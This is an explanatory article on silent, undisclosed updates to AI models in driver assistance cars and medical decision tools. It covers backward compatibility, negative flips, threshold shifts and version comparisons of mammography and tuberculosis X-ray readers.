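# Silent model replacement in driver assistance and medical decision systems

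## What silent replacement is and what users take for granted

Silent replacement happens when the maker of a deployed AI system swaps in a different version, or changes a part that affects its behaviour, without telling users what changed. It matters most where people have built habits around the old behaviour, as with cars that steer and control their own speed under a driver's supervision, or software that gives clinicians a risk score or recommendation about a particular patient. In both cases, a person remains responsible for the outcome and decides how closely to watch the system based largely on how it behaved before.

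*Software Updates*, a page of Tesla's Model S owner's manual, describes what happens when a driver switches on automatic updates. The car downloads new software wirelessly, without a workshop visit, and installs it at 2 a.m. if it is at home with more than 10% of its energy left. The phone app notifies the driver when the car schedules the installation. Release notes appear on the touchscreen afterward, and Tesla strongly recommends reading them. A driver who dislikes how the car behaves after the update cannot go back to the earlier version.

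Suppose a hospital physician's record system shows a score beside each inpatient that estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate. Over some months she has learned that patients who score above 60 usually need a visit and that those who score around 40 can usually wait. Overnight, the supplier installs a revised model. The score still appears in the same place on the screen, and she has no way to know that a different group of patients now scores above 60.

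Her situation is common. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, most often to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their health, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, a trade summary of the same data, adds that 80% used models from their electronic health record supplier (presumably 80% of those using predictive AI, since the figure exceeds 71%). An outside company can therefore change the model at most of these hospitals.

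### What counts as a silent update

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update in two slightly different ways. The paper covers general-purpose language models that providers host and sell access to, and includes a scorecard of how much those providers disclose. In the main text, a silent update is a change to a deployed system that materially affects the behaviour users see, with no corresponding public disclosure. In the table of working definitions, a disclosure counts only if it links the change to a specific named version and an effective date.

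The difference between the two wordings matters. A carmaker that mentions "better lane keeping" somewhere on its website has disclosed something, but an owner still cannot tell which software version contains the change or when it arrived. It is more useful to combine the effect from the first wording with the test from the second, and define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that alters its behaviour without a disclosure linking the change to a named version and date.

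A version, or snapshot, is one fixed and identifiable state of the software. Many providers also offer an alias, a stable name that they can point at different versions over time, so a name may not identify the version in use. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, a framework for testing language models in Swedish medicine, notes that many chat models keep the same name through updates, so performance can vary with no visible change for the user.

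Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes by where they occur:

- The model layer holds the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Further training changes them. So does distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, and so does quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision.
- The system layer is the machinery around the model. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not write), the classifiers that filter what goes in or comes out, the documents and tools the model can reach, and the routing rules that settle which model answers a request.
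- The surface layer is where the user meets the system. The same nominal model may behave differently in a chat window and through a programming interface, or the provider may substitute another model in the middle of a session.

Abraham and Bucknall do not study cars or hospital scores, but their distinction between the model layer and the system layer applies fairly well to both. Retraining the network that recognises lane markings is a model-layer change, while changing how long a driver may look away before an alert sounds, or the score at which a hospital alarm fires, is a system-layer change. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that the model is the same even though the product behaves differently. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a classifier or routing rule as a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same. They also observe that current governance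 frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, while many changes happen in the system around it.

### Degrees of silence

Sometimes the supplier gives no notice of a replacement. None of the language-model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses in its responses which route a request took, so a user sees no sign that today's question went to a different model than yesterday's.

Some update notices contain almost no useful information. Consumer Reports' *OTA Car Software Updates* describes release notes that can be quite terse, and quotes the organisation's lead technician, Michael Crossen, on phrases such as "general improvements" and "improved stability". "What does that actually mean?" he asks. "Who knows!" Such a note usually includes a version number and a date but doesn't describe the change, so it fails the stricter definition too.

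Even an informative update notice can reach a car's buyer and miss its driver. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 drivers, including people who had bought a used car or had rented or borrowed a car. Used cars make up about 70% of US passenger vehicle sales. Fewer than one in six buyers of new or used cars recalled the seller explaining what the assistance systems need to work or when they might not work as expected. Among people who drove a car with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a following distance, about 16% of borrowers and 9% of renters looked the feature up in the manual. These answers concern the systems themselves, not updates to them, but news of an update seems unlikely to reach more drivers than information about the feature does. A list of changes also helps a renter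 only if she knew the previous version. If she drives the same model at home, she may have habits that fit different software.

Finally, people may not read the information they receive. Mason and colleagues showed 3,582 respondents a message with a link to educational material about driver assistance. Eleven percent opened the link and 4% viewed any of the material. Including the respondent's own score on a test of understanding lowered the share who clicked to 6%, compared with 14% for a neutral message. This is weak evidence about release notes, since the respondents came from an online crowdsourcing platform and were partway through a questionnaire, not sitting in a car that had just changed. However, about half of the buyers with a manual said they had read about adaptive cruise control in it. The share of people who read release notes could lie anywhere between these figures.

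Under either wording, an update is not silent if the maker publishes a full, dated notice, even if nobody reads it. A driver who misses the notice knows no more than if the maker had published nothing, so a maker could end silent updating in the strict sense and still leave many users uninformed.

### What a driver assumes on engaging the system

The driver assistance systems discussed here are Level 2 on the scale that the engineering society SAE publishes and regulators have adopted. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a Level 2 system as one that gives continuous help with both steering and speed while the driver remains fully responsible for driving. According to the chart from SAE (2022), the person in the driver's seat is driving whenever such a feature is on, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering, and must supervise it constantly. The safety specialist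 Phil Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that this arrangement is safe only if the driver supervising it can intervene effectively when needed, which he calls "easier said than done".

Many drivers assume their cars can do more than the Level 2 label allows. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that 53% of regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as were 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. These answers are four years old, and the software sold under those names has presumably changed since.

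Even a careful driver assumes, when switching the system on, that it is available, will handle this road as it did yesterday, will give a warning before it fails, and has the same limits as before. Tesla promises none of this in its manuals, with or without an update.

If something obstructs or blinds a camera, the car displays a message and Autopilot features may not be available, according to Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings*. Updates also sometimes reset a driver's settings to the default, as Consumer Reports points out. The driver may then find a function turned off, or on with a different following distance.

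The assumption about the road rests on experience. In the survey by Mason and colleagues, most of the car buyers who tried to learn about adaptive cruise control did so by driving with it, and buyers rated driving as the largest contributor to their understanding. This is a sensible but incomplete way to learn, since Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the car can swerve suddenly even when conditions look normal. Still, a hundred uneventful trips through the same junction are some evidence about the software used on those trips. Once that software is replaced, how much of the evidence applies to the new version depends on how alike the two versions are, which the driver has no way to judge. Even a version that is better on average can fail in places the old one handled (researchers measure this as compatibility).

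A driver may expect two kinds of warning. One is an alert that the system is about to hand back control, but sudden manoeuvres of the sort Tesla describes leave little time for it. The other is an alert that sounds when the driver stops paying attention. A newer edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* states that this monitoring may fail to alert an inattentive driver, and that the absence of a warning does not make it safe to disengage from driving. A driver who has learned to glance away until the chime sounds is relying on a setting that an update can change.

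A user's belief about a system's limits is part of what psychologists call a mental model, which here means what the user believes the system does and where it fails. Kim (2024), in *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, includes the system's purpose, function and limitations in this model, along with the driver's own responsibilities, and notes that drivers may need to revise it after an update that changes how the car steers or brakes. Reading about the limits once is not enough to know them. Tesla says its list of difficult situations covers only a fraction of the possible ones, and according to its *About this Owner Information*, the touchscreen manual is specific to the car's software version, while copies elsewhere may not match the vehicle.

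### What a clinician assumes on reading a score

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians scores, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. Much of it is predictive AI, which *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* defines as algorithms that generate risk scores or outcome predictions from clinical data. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* describes a newer form, language models that review notes, help plan treatment and match patients to trials while the clinician works. That review also cites American Medical Association figures showing that the share of physicians using AI in practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026. Those figures include tools for paperwork and scheduling, so the share who use decision support must be smaller.

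The physician using the deterioration score assumes that a given score still means what it did before. If one in five patients with a score of 60 used to deteriorate, she expects the same rate now. With a language model, the same assumption applies to wording. How much weight she should give to "consider a biopsy" depends on how often that version of the model suggests it.

She also assumes that the validation study describes the version she is using. *Validation is not enough* observes that people treat validation results, openly or tacitly, as evidence that a model will stay reliable after deployment. With commercial language models, it can be impossible even to check which version a study tested. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that the vendor may not disclose a detailed version identifier or guarantee that the model stayed unchanged during the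 study.

And she assumes that the threshold still fits. The threshold is the score above which the output triggers an action, such as an alert or a recall for further tests. Two proportions describe how well a system does at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Breast screening supplies realistic values: Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled nine studies and arrived at a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%, with wide variation between studies. Applied to 10,000 women of whom 100 have cancer (a round number for illustration), those rates give these counts:

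| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| No cancer | 752 | 9,148 | 9,900 |
| Total | 825 | 9,175 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 73 out of 100, from the top row, and specificity is 9,148 out of 9,900, from the row below. Lowering the threshold moves women from "not flagged" to "flagged" in both rows, so the system catches more cancers and raises more false alarms.

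An update can have that effect without anyone changing the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the new version adds five points to every woman's score. Everyone who used to score between 55 and 60 now triggers a recall, as if someone had lowered the threshold to 55. If specificity falls by two percentage points as a result, the system flags another 198 healthy women.

Adding five points to every woman's score would not change the area under the curve (AUC), the most common summary of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same. Ciurescu and colleagues make the general point that two systems can have the same AUC and behave very differently at the threshold a programme uses. A supplier could therefore report unchanged accuracy in good faith while the clinic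 recalls more women.

### Replacement and drift

A recall list can also grow without a replacement, through drift, where the model stays fixed and the world around it changes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* defines data drift as a systematic shift in the distribution of a model's inputs. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, separate drift over time from drift between settings, as when a hospital installs a model that its developers trained on another hospital's patients. Either kind may come from changes in the population, the workflow or the way staff carry out tests.

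To ward staff, a replaced model and a change in patients can look identical. If alerts rise by a third in January, the reason may be influenza or a new release. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, distinguishes vendor-driven updates from local changes in analysers, methods and patients because they may need different monitoring. One way to tell them apart is to rerun stored cases. An unchanged risk model will give the same input the same score as last year, even if the patients on the ward have changed, while a replaced model generally will not. This check is harder with language models because many vary their answers from one run to the next, so a clinic would have to compare many runs.

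A supplier's software release can change a model's results even when the model and the patients stay the same. Ong and colleagues exported one eye scan in three file formats and ran the same model, which marks out the layers of the eye, on each. It traced the layers correctly in one format and made errors in the other two because of pixel differences that are hard to see. They also describe an upgrade to a manufacturer's image-management software that altered the resolution and metadata of the files it produced. Rerunning stored cases would expose such a change only if the clinic had kept the raw scans and put them through every processing step again, including the image-management software.

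## Why a more accurate model can make its user less safe

People who work with a model for long enough learn where it tends to be wrong and stop following it there. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) builds a theory of model updates on this observation. In its setup, the model recommends an action for each case, and the user either accepts the recommendation or decides for herself, then finds out whether she was right. Over many rounds she learns when to accept the model's recommendations, but an update can make some of what she has learned false.

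In their example, a doctor uses a model to predict which discharged patients will return to hospital, so that she can enrol them in a costly support programme. The model is right 95% of the time, and after a year she concludes that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She keeps accepting its advice about them, so some of them get the wrong care.

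*Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (Liu and Hiraoka, 2019) defines over-trust as trusting the system in a situation it cannot handle. An update can also make a driver over-trust the system without changing the driver's beliefs, if the new version cannot handle a situation that the old one could. Liu and Hiraoka add that a driver can hardly tell in real time whether the system is handling the situation, so people mostly recognise over-trust afterwards.

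### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 800 are common and 200 are hard. The old model gets 792 of the common cases and 108 of the hard ones right. Its user knows this, so she accepts its answers on the common cases and decides the hard ones herself, getting 170 right. The new model gets 752 common cases and 188 hard ones right, for a total of 940, compared with the old model's 900.

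| | Common cases (800) | Hard cases (200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 792 | 108 | 900 |
| New model alone | 752 | 188 | 940 |
| Old model with its user | 792 | 170 | 962 |
| New model, user unaware | 752 | 170 | 922 |
| New model, user told and accepting everything | 752 | 188 | 940 |

As long as the user keeps her habits, an update can change her results only on the cases where she accepts the model's answer. The new model gets 80 more hard cases right, but this doesn't help her because she doesn't use its answers there. It also gets 40 more common cases wrong, and she accepts all of those wrong answers. Her score falls from 962 to 922 even though the model's accuracy has risen by four percentage points.

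If she hears about the update and responds by accepting everything, she scores 940. Not telling her about the update therefore accounts for 18 of the 40 lost cases. The other 22 come from the incompatibility, since the new model fails on common cases that the old one handled, so notice alone does not bring her back to 962.

That last step depends on how well she would do on the common cases unaided. If she could get 774 of the 800 right, she could leave the hard cases to the model, take over the common ones and be back at 962. She would need to know which kind of case had got worse and have time to decide 800 cases instead of 200, and a notice reading "improved accuracy" helps with neither. She could realistically respond to such a notice by accepting all the model's answers. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust after an update had reduced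 performance, and often assumed improvement by default.

A different update could have the same overall accuracy without lowering the user's score. If the new version still got 792 common cases right and improved to 148 on the hard ones, its total would again be 940, but a user unaware of the update would still score 962. If a notice persuaded her to accept all of the model's answers, she would drop to 940, so in this case a vague announcement would be worse than none.

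The argument holds only under four conditions. The user must have learned the old model's weak spots reasonably well, which takes feedback, and she must act on what she has learned. The cases where she accepts the model's output must include more new errors than new successes, and she must be unable to spot those errors from the case itself. The calculation also gives every error equal weight, which is plainly wrong on the road, where failing to detect one lorry matters more than a great many clumsy lane changes.

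### Compatibility and negative flips

Bansal and colleagues measure the overlap between versions with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}$$

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. This global measure covers every case, while local compatibility covers only the cases where a particular user trusts the model. A developer with thousands of customers can't track each one's habits, so the global measure is the practical one, though it is stricter than any single user needs.

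Most later work counts the failures instead. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate (NFR) as a share of all cases, which ties it to compatibility:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{negative flips}}{\text{all cases}} = \text{old accuracy} \times (1 - C)$$

Published rates are not always comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the same name for the share of previously correct cases that flip, which is 1 − C.

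The totals in the worked example don't show which cases each version got right, but the number of negative flips must be between 40 and 60, so compatibility is between 93.3% and 95.6%. Although the update led its user to get 40 more cases wrong, those percentages sound reassuring.

A high compatibility score can also mislead when the new model makes very few errors, because the score will be high even if all of those errors are new. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a second score, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses the complement, negative flip impact, which is the share of those errors that are negative flips. In the worked example, negative flip impact is at least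 two-thirds, since 40 or more of the new model's 60 errors are new.

### Training the new version to keep the old successes

Ordinary training penalises a model for putting low probability on the right answer and takes no account of the version that the model will replace. Bansal and colleagues add a term that does. If *L* is the ordinary penalty on a case, the new penalty is

$$L_c = L + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{old version right}] \cdot L$$

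where the bracketed term is 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 otherwise. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training. Setting it to 1 makes a mistake count double wherever the old version succeeded, and higher values push the new version harder towards keeping those successes.

In 2019 they tested how compatible a new model is with the old one when it is trained without the extra term. The models predicted whether a convicted person will reoffend, whether a borrower will fail to repay, or whether a patient will die in hospital. For each task they trained the old model on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

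| Task | Type of model | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital death | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Small neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Small neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital death | Small neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

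Every new model was better than its predecessor, yet each failed on at least 24% of the cases its predecessor had got right. A compatibility score of 0.40 is startling for an improved model. The threshold between "yes" and "no" may partly explain it, since compatibility depends on that threshold and AUC does not. The models were small, and their training data grew 25-fold, a much bigger change than most product releases involve. The results therefore show that incompatibility can be severe, but not how severe it is in current cars or hospitals.

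Bansal and colleagues found that, with the extra term, compatibility rose at first with little loss of accuracy. Further gains reduced accuracy substantially only when compatibility was already high. They also tried penalties that train the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but these did worse. The researchers attributed this to the old model being less accurate and poorly calibrated.

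Yan and colleagues, working on image recognition, got nearly the opposite result. They trained the same network twice on the same photographs, and 6.44% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. A penalty of the same form as Bansal's lowered this only to 5.72%, and on another set of photographs it raised the rate from 7.77% to 11.07%. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked much better. Their method, focal distillation, pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's on every image, with extra weight on images the old model got right. It cut the flips to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. The two teams' results probably differ because Bansal's old model was trained on 200 examples and was a poor one to imitate, while Yan's was as good as its replacement. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks for each version brought flips down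 to 1.70%, but running 16 networks for every prediction takes too much computation for most uses.

### How common flips are and where they fall

A developer can cause negative flips without intending to change anything. When Srivastava and colleagues retrained a simple credit-scoring model on identical data, varying only the random starting point and the order of the examples, the new copy kept 94.5% of the old copy's correct answers. Yan and colleagues found that two large image networks, each 78.3% accurate, differed on 10.4% of the test images. If flips in both directions are equally common, about 5.2% of images go from right to wrong.

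An improved model also gets some cases wrong that the old model got right. In Yan's tests, moving from a smaller image network to a larger one lowered the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. About 9.3% of the images went from wrong to right and 4.9% from right to wrong.

The losses can also fall mostly on one kind of input. Srivastava and colleagues simulated an update to a character-reading model that added a much larger but partly mislabelled set of examples. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, while accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%. The update would have broken a fraud check that relied on telling "G00gle" from "Google", and anyone checking only overall accuracy would have missed the failure.

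According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories. This would apply to an image reader that learns to report additional findings. The paper's remedy protects the old categories but may make the model fit the new ones less well. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures flips when developers change only the retriever, the component that finds documents relevant to a query. A hospital could therefore see negative flips even if its language model stays the same. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to robustness against manipulated inputs, which a model may lose in an update.

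Users could protect themselves better if they could predict which cases will flip, for instance by taking more care where the old version was unsure. Sheng and Lu tested this on updates to open language models with about seven to nine billion parameters. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well. Across five updates, it ranked a flipped case above an unflipped one 74% to 84% of the time. On one set of programming problems the range was 44% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%, though that set contained few flips. No other signal worked across all tasks and updates either. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model, but this clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they discuss, by 1.8 percentage points. Larger models with explicit reasoning may behave differently, but these results give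 a clinician or driver little reason to expect the new errors to appear where the old version seemed unsure.

### A fixed threshold on a shifted scale

An update can do harm even if nobody has learned anything about the model. In the breast screening example, adding five points to every score had the same effect as lowering the threshold. More generally, if the new version changes each old score *s* to *g(s)* and keeps patients in the same order, an alert set to fire at *t* now fires for everyone whose old score was at least *g*⁻¹(*t*).

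An ordinary change of training data is enough to shift the scale, because a risk model learns how common an outcome was in its training records as well as what predicts it. Suppose developers move from records in which 10% of patients deteriorated to records in which 20% did, and nothing else differs. A well-fitted model's predicted odds of deterioration will then be 2.25 times as high for every patient, which is the ratio of the new overall odds (20 to 80) to the old (10 to 90). A hospital that alerts at a predicted risk of 25% will start alerting on patients whose risk was about 13% under the old version.

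The scale can also shift because the model has improved. If the old version overestimated risk and staff chose a threshold to suit it, a version whose predictions match the true rates will produce fewer alerts at the same threshold. The ward will then miss more patients, even though the scores are more accurate.

This argument assumes that the threshold stays fixed and that a fair number of patients score close to it. It doesn't apply to a ward that visits its ten highest-scoring patients each morning, because a pure shift of scale doesn't change the ranking. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles and Denton, 2023) points out that existing compatibility measures depend on thresholds and so are poorly suited to such uses. It proposes a measure based on how the two versions of a model rank patients. In a test on predicting deaths, the paper's training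 method raised this measure by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035), while the models stayed about as accurate. However, a measure built only on ranks would miss a pure shift of scale.

A supplier can cancel a known shift by moving the threshold to *g(t)*. But a threshold set on past data may not perform the same on future patients. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated a series of updates to hospital risk models and set the threshold after each one to catch 90% of cases. On later patients, both sensitivity and specificity fluctuated widely.

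### Retraining on records that the model has altered

That simulation, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, mainly examines what happens when developers retrain a model on records made while staff were using it. Suppose a model flags a patient as likely to die, the staff step in, and the patient lives. The record now pairs a dangerous set of test results with a good outcome, which Vaid and colleagues call a label inversion. A new version trained on many such records learns to underestimate the danger of those results. The more useful the old version was, the more misleading the records made while it was in use.

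The study used about 130,000 critical care admissions from two hospital systems. For the retraining test, the researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next by changing the outcome for a fraction of the patients it had correctly flagged. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. At the lowest fraction tested, 5%, the model had a specificity of 0.27 after one round of retraining, compared with 0.44 when no outcomes were changed. Among 1,000 patients who would have survived anyway, this means 730 false alarms instead of 560. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

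ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the range in the published version as a loss of 9% to 39% of the model's specificity after one retraining. These losses are relative, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.27 counts as 39%, at the top of the range. Averaged over all rounds at the same 5%, specificity was 0.48 against 0.60, a loss of 20%.

The simulation by Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff neglect some patients whom the model rates as low-risk, so it changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly left unflagged. With a death rate of 10%, chosen here for illustration, 1,000 admissions include 100 deaths. The model flags 90 of these patients, and at the 5% rate staff save four or five. It leaves about 396 of the 900 survivors unflagged, and neglect kills about four of them. The simulation would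 then add about as many deaths as it prevents. The added deaths among low-scoring patients could account for much of the lost specificity, because catching 90% of deaths would require a lower threshold. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining harms a model even with little or no neglect.

Using one model can also make another worse. When the use of a kidney injury model prevented some deaths, a new mortality model trained on the resulting records lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. A hospital that uses one supplier's current model could therefore worsen the next version of another supplier's model.

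This mechanism applies to predictions about the future that staff can act on. Vaid and colleagues consider diagnostic models immune to label inversion because treatment cannot change what a patient already had, so a model that reads mammograms would be largely unaffected. The mechanism also assumes that developers retrain without correcting for the model's influence. Removing the patients whose care the model had changed, or marking them in the data, improved some measures but did not fully restore specificity. Either correction requires a record of which predictions staff acted on, and a supplier that retrains without telling the hospital may never ask for one. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* warns that indiscriminate updates will cause false alarms and unnecessary testing. Announcing the new version would not prevent these errors, because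 they come from the training data.

### When an unannounced update does no harm

Many silent updates are presumably harmless, and some help. A user who always accepts the model's answers gets the full benefit of a better model, whether or not she is told about the update. In the worked example, her score rises from 900 to 940. Someone who ignores the model is unaffected, and a new user has no habits formed on the old one. Even a user who carefully chooses which answers to accept gains if the update improves the model on those cases. If the new model had got 796 of the 800 common cases right, she would have scored 966 without knowing that anything had changed.

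Low compatibility does not always mean danger. Srivastava and colleagues note that test sets may contain cases that are rare in real use, and that it can make sense to give up some compatibility for accuracy when the stakes are low. New errors on cases the old model got right also matter less to a user who already checks that kind of case herself.

Holding back an update also carries risks. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that without updates, a model may get worse as diseases and medical practice change. If a car fails to brake for stopped vehicles, a repair protects drivers who never knew about the fault, and it would be unreasonable to delay it until each of them had read a notice.

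A silent update is safe for the user in the worked example if the new model does at least as well as the old one on the cases where she accepts its answer, and if any threshold is adjusted to match changes in the scores. A supplier can count negative flips on its own test set, but it may not know in which cases a particular ward accepts the model's answer or what alarm threshold the ward has set.

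## Old and new versions of medical AI run on the same patients

Counting negative flips requires both versions, a set of cases and the right answer for each case. Screening programmes have the cases and the answers because they keep their images for years and eventually learn which people were ill. Researchers have used these archives to compare successive versions of several commercial products.

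### Breast screening in Norway

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial mammogram reader, on 117,709 BreastScreen Norway examinations from 2009 to 2018. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. Version 2.1, which became available to clinics in December 2024, has a different architecture from version 1.7 and, according to its maker, more varied training data.

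Radiologists had found 737 of the women's 937 cancers at screening. The other 200 were interval cancers, most of which were diagnosed within two years of a screening that had found nothing. The new version raised the AUC across both kinds from 0.908 to 0.928, so it ranks examinations better. The results for individual cancers changed as follows.

| | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
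| Score 10 from both versions | 631 | 66 |
| Rose to 10 with version 2.1 | 58 | 23 |
| Fell from 10 with version 2.1 | 11 | 24 |
| Below 10 from both versions | 37 | 87 |
| Total | 737 | 200 |

Compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If a score of 10 counts as correct for a woman with cancer, compatibility was 98.3% (631 of 642) for screen-detected cancers and 73.3% (66 of 90) for interval cancers. The update changed whether 47 of the 200 interval cancers received a score of 10. Because 24 lost that score and 23 gained it, the total only fell from 90 to 89.

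The gap between 98% and 73% probably comes from how the two groups arose. Radiologists could see the screen-detected cancers, and most of these are presumably plain enough that any good model scores them well above the cut-off. Interval cancers were not detected at screening, and some left only a faint sign on the image or none at all. Both radiologists had rated 20 of the 24 whose scores fell as normal. A cancer with a faint sign can score above the cut-off in one version of the model and below it in another. Some of the old version's successes may also have been luck, since it gave a 10 to about one examination in ten whether or not the woman had cancer. Larsen and colleagues did not check where on the image the software had placed its marks, so they could not tell which high scores were due to chance.

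The lower figure arguably matters more. Radiologists had caught all 737 screen-detected cancers without AI, so in a programme like this one the software could help mostly with interval cancers, where the two versions disagree most.

The new version also gave more top scores to women without cancer, about 101 per 1,000 examinations compared with 96. The rise was larger among the 3,071 examinations after which radiologists had recalled a woman and found no cancer. Version 1.7 gave 774 of these a 10, and version 2.1 gave 963 a 10. Radiologists had already recalled all these women, so the 189 extra top scores aren't additional false alarms. But the new version more often gives a top score when radiologists wrongly suspect cancer, which could make it a less useful check on them.

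The update's effect on patients depends on how a screening programme uses the score. In MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish city of Malmö that used version 1.7, two radiologists read each examination that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest. Under that rule, the update would add a second reader for 58 of the Norwegian screen-detected cancers and remove one for 11. The Norwegian radiologists had originally disagreed on 23 of those 58, with one calling the examination normal and the other not. A single reader picked at random would have missed about half of those 23, so the update looks like a clear gain for such a programme.

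But that estimate assumes that the radiologists would have read the images as they did without AI. They may look harder after seeing a score of 10 and relax after seeing a 4. The archive holds no readings made with either version's scores in view, so it cannot show which cancers radiologists would have recalled or dismissed. Larsen and colleagues say that the resulting recall and false-positive rates remain unknown. Tests for market approval don't always measure how radiologists perform with the software. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* lists how makers tested updated products for the US market. The test of Transpara 1.3 included 14 radiologists and the test of 1.6 included 18, while the tests of versions 1.5 and 1.7 covered only the software on its own.

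### Three tuberculosis readers and three kinds of shift

Tuberculosis programmes in places short of radiologists can use software to read chest X-rays. Anyone whose X-ray scores above a threshold then gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test. The World Health Organization recommended three such products in 2021: CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit's INSIGHT CXR. Their developers regularly release new versions under the same brand. Makers of laboratory tests, by contrast, usually give an improved version a new name, as Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*.

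Codlin and colleagues ran INSIGHT CXR 3.1 and 3.9 on X-rays of 2,708 people from a screening campaign in Ho Chi Minh City. A sputum test had found tuberculosis in 280 of them. The median score rose from 0.35 with version 3.1 to 0.61 with version 3.9, and it rose for people both with and without the disease. The researchers then applied 0.217, the threshold at which version 3.1 caught 90% of cases, to both versions. They also found the threshold at which version 3.9 caught the same number of cases.

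| Version and threshold | Cases caught (of 280) | False alarms (of 2,428) | Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 people without TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 at 0.217 | 253 | 1,315 | 45.8% | 542 |
| 3.9 at 0.217 | 270 | 1,868 | 23.1% | 769 |
| 3.9 at 0.480 | 253 | 1,380 | 43.2% | 568 |

A programme that installed version 3.9 without changing its threshold would find 17 more patients but also raise 553 more false alarms, about 33 for each additional patient. Its laboratory would have to run 36% more tests. After the researchers reset the threshold, the new version did no better than the old one. Its AUC was higher (0.78 against 0.76), but most of the improvement was at thresholds too strict for screening.

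The last column doesn't represent healthy people in general, because the sample includes few people with clear lungs. The campaign X-rayed 30,135 people and sent 3,231 for a sputum test, mainly those whose X-rays an on-site radiologist had already read as suggesting tuberculosis. Both versions would raise far fewer false alarms per 1,000 among everyone who came for screening, but the study doesn't give enough data to work out how many.

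Codlin and colleagues report totals for each version but not which patients' results changed. At the unchanged threshold, the old version correctly cleared 1,113 people and the new one only 560, so compatibility among people without tuberculosis was at most 50%. At the reset threshold, each version missed 27 patients. The finding of "no significant difference" is consistent with both versions missing the same 27 people, or with the new version missing 27 whom the old one would have caught.

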